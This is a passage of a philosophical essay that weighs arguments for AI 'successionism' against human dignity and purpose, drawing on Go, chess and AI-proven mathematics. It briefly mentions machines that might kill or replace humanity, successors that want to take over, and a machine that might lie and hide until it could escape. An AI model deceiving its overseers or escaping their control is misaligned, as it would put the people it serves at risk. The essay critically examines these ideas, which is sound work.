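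Humanity may also have less to pass on than the idea of an heir suggests. Minsky cited experiments, reviewed by Thomas Landauer, in which people could learn and later remember no more than about two bits a second for any length of time, or about three billion bits in a century of twelve-hour days. At that rate, everything that eight billion people could remember would fit on roughly 100,000 large hard disks. Storing that information would not be enough for humanity to survive in its heir, which would also have to find meaning in it. Leithauser doubted that immortal minds could do so with human art. People respond to Hamlet's thoughts about death partly because they share his helplessness before it, and Leithauser expected much of what people now revere to "suffer in translation".

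### A better heir and the people already here

The third step would not follow even if the heir were conscious and affectionate. If a happier and more talented family killed a couple and moved into their house, the house might contain more happiness, but the newcomers' happiness would not make up for the couple's deaths.

It therefore matters how machines would replace people. Machines might spread through space while people stayed on Earth. People might choose to have fewer children over several centuries, until the last of them died of old age. Or machines might kill or sterilise people against their will. Chin and colleagues treat ceasing to exist as a complete loss of the ability to set goals. In the first case, people could keep control over their own lives, although they would no longer shape the wider future. In the second, each person could keep that control until she died, provided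 that nobody had manipulated her into not having children.

The argument for succession gives very little reason to prefer killing people to living alongside them. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so machines could leave one to people and still have all the others. If machine lives are valuable, that is a reason to create them but hardly a reason to kill anyone. The only people who must disagree are those who want the greatest possible total value and would not give up one star in 100 billion to spare eight billion people who want to live.

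Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that people should save it from extinction. They consider an artificial successor only for a case where humanity is close to dying out, for example because of an incurable virus. Panickssery also thinks a worthy successor is worth trying to build if extinction is nearly inevitable. The heir would then replace nobody, and even people who reject succession could prefer it to leaving nothing behind.

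### Loyalty to one's own species

Successionists may suspect that people resist these arguments out of prejudice. Larry Page, a founder of Google, reportedly accused Musk of this at a party in California. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalled that Page called Musk a speciesist for treating some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon. Walter Isaacson added in his 2023 biography of Musk that Page asked why a conscious machine would be less valuable than a conscious human, and that Musk replied that he was pro-human. Neither account comes from Page, and the two give different years.

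The charge of speciesism comes from arguments about animals. Peter Singer, who popularized the term in *Animal Liberation* (1975), holds that similar interests deserve equal consideration regardless of species. This is still a minority view. A review, *Bernstein on Moral Status*, calls the belief that humans matter more than other animals the overarching moral dogma of the day. But if a pig's pain matters as much as similar pain in a person, it is hard to see why a machine's pain would matter less.

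Singer's principle is still not enough to support successionism. A machine that feels nothing has no interests to consider, while people who want to go on living have a very strong interest in doing so. The principle also applies only to beings that exist or will exist. Deciding not to build successors is therefore not prejudice against them, just as a couple's decision not to have a child is not prejudice against that child. Some utilitarians would object that failing to create a happy being is a loss in itself, so Page's argument depends on a disputed theory about possible beings as well as on fairness.

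Bernard Williams attacked the charge of prejudice in "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006, after his death. Sutton asks people to take the point of view of the universe, and Williams denied that there is one. He argued that people matter to people, and that in ordinary life "he's a human being" is a perfectly good reason for helping someone. Racists, by contrast, seldom cite skin colour alone and usually add a false claim about intelligence or character. If wise, benevolent aliens concluded after fair consideration that the world would be better without humans, Williams thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

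Singer replied in 2009 that people have been asked this question before, in wars and ethnic conflicts, by those who wanted loyalty to silence doubt. A German in 1940, for example, had good reasons not to side with Germany. A commenter raised a related objection to *Alignment and succession*, which states that people are allowed to have goals without justifying them in objective language. The commenter answered that AI developers could then defend building successors in the same way, as could the successors if they wanted to take over.

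Partiality is easier to defend if it has limits. A father may rescue his own child from a burning house before his neighbour's, but he may not push the neighbour's child back inside to make room on the ladder. Similarly, people may refuse to give up their place to machines, but they may not do whatever they like to machines that can suffer. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argues that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. If such systems turned out to be conscious, he would have a strong case for treating them well or not building them, but people could do either without giving up their place.

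### Replacement by transformed humans

Some people who reject AI heirs would still like a different species to take over. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, complains in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that talk of successionism hides this. Torres separates two kinds of replacement. In one, autonomous AI displaces people as an invasive species displaces the animals on an island. In the other, people merge with machines or upload their minds, and these transformed humans replace the biological species. Torres thinks the second idea is widespread in Silicon Valley and that its supporters often object strongly to the first.

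*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) gives the investor Peter Thiel as an example. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying that it should. He then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

The two kinds of replacement are very different for someone who transforms herself, because she may survive, but they may differ little for someone who declines. Torres grants that a person can want posthumans to exist and ordinary humans to live on beside them, but finds this "coexistence view" totally implausible. Torres argues that posthumans would have no use for humans and could find better uses for the resources humans consume.

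This repeats the pessimists' argument about outcompetition, and it too overlooks that people often protect those who are of no use to them. Posthumans who were once human might also keep some affection for parents and friends who stayed human. Torres is right, though, that anyone who promises coexistence should explain what would protect the weaker side. The article is less fair to particular people. It names Sam Altman and Dario Amodei among its examples, while conceding that Amodei would probably never publicly say that humans should die out, but someone can hope to merge with AI or upload their mind without wanting the rest of humanity gone.

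### Musk's bootloader

Musk has wavered on whether humanity is only a means to something else. On 3 August 2014 he wrote on Twitter, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was unfortunately becoming more probable. Davis writes in Arena Magazine that Musk had been worried since 2012, when Demis Hassabis of DeepMind pointed out that a hostile superintelligence could follow people to Mars. On 2 April 2025 Musk repeated the prediction but no longer said he hoped it was wrong.

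On 5 October 2026 Musk presented the same role as an achievement, posting that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took him to mean that AI should replace humanity, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. Musk's wording does not settle whether he meant this. A bootloader can stay on the disk after doing its job, so humans could remain too, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) notes that he was still warning about AI safety. But superintelligence could meet his condition with no people left alive.

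Two months later, Musk drew back from this view and declined to reduce humanity to a bootloader. He was speaking in the first episode of a Tablet podcast, which 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026) covered on 3 December. He argued that civilisation needs humans as a backup because they have proved themselves on Earth, whereas nobody has yet shown that digital superintelligence is reliable. For the same reason, he wants people to have more children and to settle on other planets. He still thought that people might look like a tribe of chimpanzees beside digital intelligence, and that the chance of its destroying all or nearly all of them was not zero.

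Keeping people as a backup gives them a use, whereas in early 2026 Musk hoped only that AI would find them interesting. But a backup is worth keeping only while the main system might fail, so this reason for keeping people would disappear if superintelligence ran reliably for a few centuries or made better backups of its own. Musk would then have to rely on the answer he reportedly gave Page, that he is pro-human.

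## Human worth and purpose after being surpassed

Musk reportedly told Page that he was pro-human, and anyone who is pro-human cares about people whether or not they are useful. Step 4 of the argument is harsher, because it holds that people without usefulness or control have a good future only if they have a tie to whatever surpassed them. A good future depends both on whether people still matter and on whether their lives still have a point, and a person can have one without the other. A billionaire's son may be safe and loved and still find nothing worth doing. A doctor whose government persecutes her people may never doubt the point of her work, though officials treat her as if she didn't matter.

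### Price and dignity

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known reason for thinking that people matter however badly they perform. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. Something of equal value can replace a thing that has a price, but nothing can replace a thing that has dignity. Kant thought that skill, hard work, wit and a lively imagination have a price, but that people have dignity because they can act on moral principles they set for themselves.

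Being surpassed at a skill doesn't weaken a person's claim not to be harmed. Suppose a taxi firm replaces its drivers with self-driving cars that are safer. If one of the cars hits a former driver, the firm can't excuse itself by pointing out that he drove worse than the car does. People already follow this rule among themselves. Courts, for example, convict thieves without considering how capable their victims are.

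Dignity in Kant's sense doesn't come in amounts, so a machine that reasoned better than people could not have more of it. If the machine acted on moral principles of its own, it might have the same dignity as people. Kant's account doesn't easily cover babies and people with severe dementia, who can't act on principles. Many philosophers therefore base moral standing on the capacity to suffer, or to have a life that goes well or badly. This changes who has moral standing, but it still gives nobody a reason to disregard a person because a machine outperforms her.

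Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to calling AI "superhuman" because she thinks the word reduces a human being to a performer of tasks, and so devalues people's ability to direct their own lives. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a conference in September 2023 how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She agrees with him that governments urgently need to govern powerful AI better.

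OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", is a good example of what Vallor objects to. By that measure, a man who gives up his job for a year to nurse his dying mother has achieved nothing. Vallor is right that the measure leaves out much of what people value in one another. But a system can be dangerous without being more than human in her sense, just as a car can injure pedestrians without having empathy or self-reflection.

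### Standing without protection

Moral standing alone does not protect anyone. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many after short lives in crowded sheds. Few people who eat meat believe that a pig's pain doesn't matter, and many countries have laws against animal cruelty, though these often exempt standard farming practices. Enslaved people also had dignity, and their owners ignored it for centuries.

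Recognizing the moral standing of others has sometimes changed how the powerful behave. Britain's Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and the European Union's ban on barren battery cages for hens took effect in 2012. The hens depended on people who cared and could outvote those who didn't. Enslaved people could do more for themselves, because they could rebel, escape and argue in a language their owners understood. People living under superintelligence could argue too, but arguments would help them only if the machines, or whoever controlled the machines, cared whether those arguments were right.

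Human worth therefore doesn't determine whether humans survive. It also doesn't support step 4, because people could be safe without any partnership if the machines respected their claims.

Some writers hope that biology gives people a more lasting advantage. Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, concedes that AI may surpass people at almost everything and even become self-aware. He argues that it will still lack a central nervous system, which lets people feel pain, joy and love. In his view, only a being that feels these things can fully understand what its actions do to others, and a reliable ethics depends on that understanding. He thinks an AI without it would resemble a psychopath, who is kind only while kindness serves some purpose. Stewart concludes that people should continue to lead, and that deleting even a conscious AI would not be immoral.

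Feeling helps people to be good but does not guarantee it. Tyrants have had central nervous systems, and so do the psychopaths Stewart uses as a warning. People can also know that inflicting an injury is wrong without having suffered it, as a sighted judge knows that blinding someone is wrong. Stewart holds that the ability to feel is what matters morally, and pigs have nervous systems too, so his test would give them some of the moral standing he claims for people.

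Stewart also argues that nobody could ever build an equivalent of a nervous system, because reproducing its evolution might take a computer the size of the solar system and hundreds of millions of years. But engineers built aircraft without repeating the evolution of birds, and the complexity of feeling's evolution doesn't show whether they could build feeling without repeating it. Even if Stewart is right on every point, he has explained why people ought to lead, but that wouldn't make a more capable machine follow them. He himself expects that such a machine might lie and hide until it could escape. People would still have the advantage of knowing directly what hurts them, so a machine that wanted to treat them well would have to ask, as a doctor asks a patient where the pain is.

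### Purposes in a solved world

Even if the machines treat people well, people may still lose their sense of purpose. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world", where technology can do everything it could ever do and society governs itself well. He calls the loss of paid work in such a world *shallow redundancy*, since people can still fill their days with exercise, study and children. He worries more about *deep redundancy*, in which those activities lose their practical point as well. If a pill makes people as fit as running does, a man who runs only for his health no longer has a reason to run. Bostrom also considers whether technology could remove the practical reasons for shopping, learning and parenting.

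Bernard Suits had already proposed an answer in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole and could carry it there, but she accepts rules that forbid this because without them there would be no golf. Suits thought that if machines supplied everything people needed, only games would remain to do, and that this made game-playing the ideal of existence. A more capable machine wouldn't make a game pointless, because the player has already given up easier methods in order to play.

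Suits also saw a difficulty. His Grasshopper, a character who defends a life of play, has a vision of people in utopia who come to think their lives are hardly worth living if all they do is play games. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of paid work but fears that machines will deprive people of achievement. A cure for cancer is an achievement for a researcher only if her own effort and skill helped produce it. Danaher considers two responses. In the first, people merge with machines and so keep contributing to important results, as Musk hopes. In the second, which Danaher prefers, they stop trying to be useful and devote themselves to games, crafts and communities of their own design. He thinks the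 skills and friendships of such a life are real even though the outcomes of the games affect nothing outside it.

Bostrom's list of what survives is longer than Suits's. Pleasure and close attention to something beautiful need no purpose. People can also adopt purposes, or be given one by a friend who sincerely wants them to do something unaided. Traditions and relationships supply other purposes. For example, if a woman wants to honour her grandmother by tending the grave herself, a robot can't do that for her, even if it would keep the grave tidier.

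All three accounts depend on whether a person's goal includes doing the task herself. If she only wants a parcel to reach Leeds by noon, a machine that carries it faster makes her trip pointless. The machine can't replace her if her goal is to walk to Leeds, because nobody else can do that for her.

### Running, chess and Go

A runner whose goal is to run ten kilometres in under fifty minutes loses nothing when a car passes her, but a messenger who runs for a living may lose his job to the car. In *I Am Giving Up Cycling*, Dixon makes the same point about a cyclist overtaken by a motorcycle, and notes that the Tour de France began decades after the first motorcycles. He was mocking Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, for deciding to retire in 2019.

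Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. He told a news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). In 2024 he told The New York Times that he "could no longer enjoy the game" (*Defeated by A.I., a Legend in the Board Game Go Warns*, 2024) and that losing had felt like the collapse of his entire world (The Decoder, *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI*).

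Dixon's comparison only partly fits. Cyclists don't study motorcycles to learn how to pedal, but Go professionals now train by copying AI. The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI* describes Lee's memoir, in which he says that players used to look for the best path in an abstract field and that AlphaGo turned Go into "a game with a predetermined answer". In an MIT Technology Review interview that Matovic (2026) shared with a chess forum in *Article*, Lee says that he learned Go as an art and that copying from an answer key isn't art. Lee wanted to beat other people, but he also wanted to find out how to play Go well, and for that second goal it matters a great deal that a machine already plays better.

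A top player in the same interview reacted differently, saying that AI gives him a reason to keep improving. Lee himself spoke of an era of collaboration at a demonstration in March 2026, although he knew how much stronger AI was. Kim's *Can't stop AI in Go* reports that Lee had lost to AI even with a two-stone head start, and barely won when it had 20 seconds to think and he had unlimited time.

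Ordinary people still play chess, although no human has had a realistic chance against the best programs for about twenty years. The website Chess.com had one million members in 2010 and 10 million in 2014, according to *Chess Stats*. *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026) reports 100 million in December 2022 and 250 million in early 2026. These totals include people who signed up once and never came back, but *The Board Report* (2026) gives an average of 9.7 million daily users in the first quarter of 2026, nearly 18% more than a year earlier. Many choose to play against the computer, which was the opponent in 45% of the site's games during the record month described in Watson's *Chess Boom Hits New Heights With 1 Billion Games Played In February*.

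The growth shows that unbeatable machines need not drive people away. It isn't evidence that strong programs attract players, because the company links it to documentaries and young champions. Nearly all these players also had less to lose than Lee did, because they had always known that somebody else was better.

Players have also improved since machines overtook them, at least in Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman program, to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of similar programs in 2017.

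Players also left familiar sequences earlier in the game. The researchers identified the first move in each game that made the sequence of play historically new. After AI arrived, these moves improved by 1.11 points on the researchers' index of quality, while all other moves improved by 0.60. The first new moves had scored on average 0.61 points below a player's other moves before AlphaGo, and that gap shrank to 0.09 afterwards.

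Memorising the program's moves can't explain all of this improvement. Quality rose even among the 60% or so of moves that differed from the program's choice. It also rose between moves 21 and 50, where players could hardly have memorised the right replies because 99% of games had left every known sequence by move 21. But a contributor to the discussion of *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* maintains that play after move 60 has not improved at all, and that players copy openings they don't understand. Shin and colleagues can't rule this out because they studied only the first 60 moves of each game.

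AI can also improve how people play without giving them a better reason to play. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now reproduce AI moves instead of developing their own style. Lee grants that AlphaGo found moves people had missed because of convention, but he still thinks its effect on Go was bad.

### Teaching a child

Suppose an AI tutor could teach a girl fractions in half the time her father takes, and with less frustration. Games are a poor model for his position because a golfer harms nobody by refusing to carry the ball to the hole, while a father who insists on teaching badly because it gives him a purpose harms his daughter. If he wants her to understand fractions, he should let the AI teach her. The parents Restrepo describes, who would take a sick child to the better AI doctor, reason in the same way.

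Most fathers want other things too. A father may want to know how his daughter thinks and to be the person she comes to when she is stuck. An AI tutor can't do this for him, however good it is. His daughter's love doesn't depend on his being better than other candidates, and she would not exchange him for a neighbour with a teaching degree. This part of parenthood fits Kant's description of something with no equivalent.

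The father's relationship with his daughter is still not entirely safe. Children turn to their parents for help with things like fractions, and a tutor that is always patient and available will get many of those requests instead. He might see less of her, even though he would remain irreplaceable in principle. He can find other things to do with her, which is easier if he no longer has to work.

### When the answer is already known

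Scientists are the hardest case, because a discovery can be made only once. Runners can still race even though cars are faster, but nobody can be the first to prove a theorem that a machine has already proved. In 2026, machines proved theorems first in a large part of mathematics.

On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to many famous open problems. Xiaolei Wu, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), looked at the section on group theory and found almost all the major open problems in the field. Henry Wilton compared the release to a tsunami. He argued that mathematicians built up open problems over decades as a resource that gives them long-term goals and a measure of progress. Nicholas Williams wrote that the end goal must be human understanding, but that it felt like the end of an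 era and was sad for people who like to solve problems.

Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, cried that night and woke his daughter. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had "annihilated my field of research". These reactions came in the first days after a shock, and the people who felt most strongly may have been the most likely to speak. The reactions are good evidence that these people feel a real loss, but weaker evidence of how they will feel in ten years.

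Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, took a similar experience cheerfully. He had £1 million and five years to translate a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. As he recounts on his blog in Xena's *FLT* (2026), an internal Anthropic model produced a complete version, 13.4 million lines long, in 11 days. He pointed out that the model had followed an older proof than his, and that he had also promised to add basic concepts to Lean's library and write a guide that lets people explore the modern argument. He was excited that machines could check the rest of the literature. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), he describes a PhD student who instead wondered what the point of it all was, after ChatGPT solved on its first attempt a step the student was stuck on.

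Their goals explain part of the difference. If Buzzard wants everyone to have reliable mathematics, a machine that supplies it gives him what he wants. A student who wants to show that she can do research has lost a chance to do so. Someone who wants to understand why a theorem is true may have gained or lost very little, because a proof that nobody understands leaves most of that work to do. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November, he posted a four-page announcement and a formal proof of 17 million lines. Nobody could learn why the hypothesis is true by reading a proof that long.

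Many mathematicians now say that understanding was always the aim. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls human understanding the product of mathematical work and theorems its residue. Cynics reply that mathematicians are changing their stated aim, and Buzzard admits that a few years ago many of them would have said that the biggest prizes go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. But the idea predates the threat from AI. William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians look for ways to help people understand and think about mathematics. He had learned this from his early work on structures called foliations, where he proved theorems so quickly, and explained them so little, that others abandoned the subject.

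Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes a more hopeful thought experiment by Daniel Litt. He imagines a library with a proof of every theorem and excellent guides to explain them. He thinks a mathematician there would be thrilled and would start asking questions at once. Even a machine that explained everything perfectly could not understand it for her, any more than a car could run for her. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and then joined OpenAI's safety team, expects AI to become better than professional mathematicians at what they now do. If Tsimerman is right, the mathematician in Litt's library would still have a purpose.

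A reader in Litt's library might have no salary, though, and she might be alone. Henry Bradford worries that bright young people will no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft. Steven Strogatz of Cornell, who told Thompson that he feels exhilarated on some days and discombobulated on others, grieves for the chance to add to what earlier mathematicians found, which no library could supply. More than two thousand years ago, Archimedes wrote to a colleague that later discoverers would add to his theorems, and Strogatz feels as though the letter were addressed to people like him. A reader in Litt's library could enjoy what Archimedes wrote, but anything she might add would already be on the shelf.

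Some people have tried to make their contribution before AI surpasses them. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer support and once almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, took six months' leave in 2024 to finish his projects while he was still better than AI. "I want them to be mine," he told Quanta Magazine. Others want to keep some work human. Members of the Association for Human Mathematics promise not to publish what AI produces, and one of them, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, refuses to use AI at all. Chess players have long had a similar rule against using programs during games. The rule takes nothing away from chess, because a tournament is only meant to show which person plays best. But a mathematician who ignores a machine's proof may spend three years on a question whose answer any colleague can look up, and she will have to decide whether that work is still research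 or has become a game like chess.
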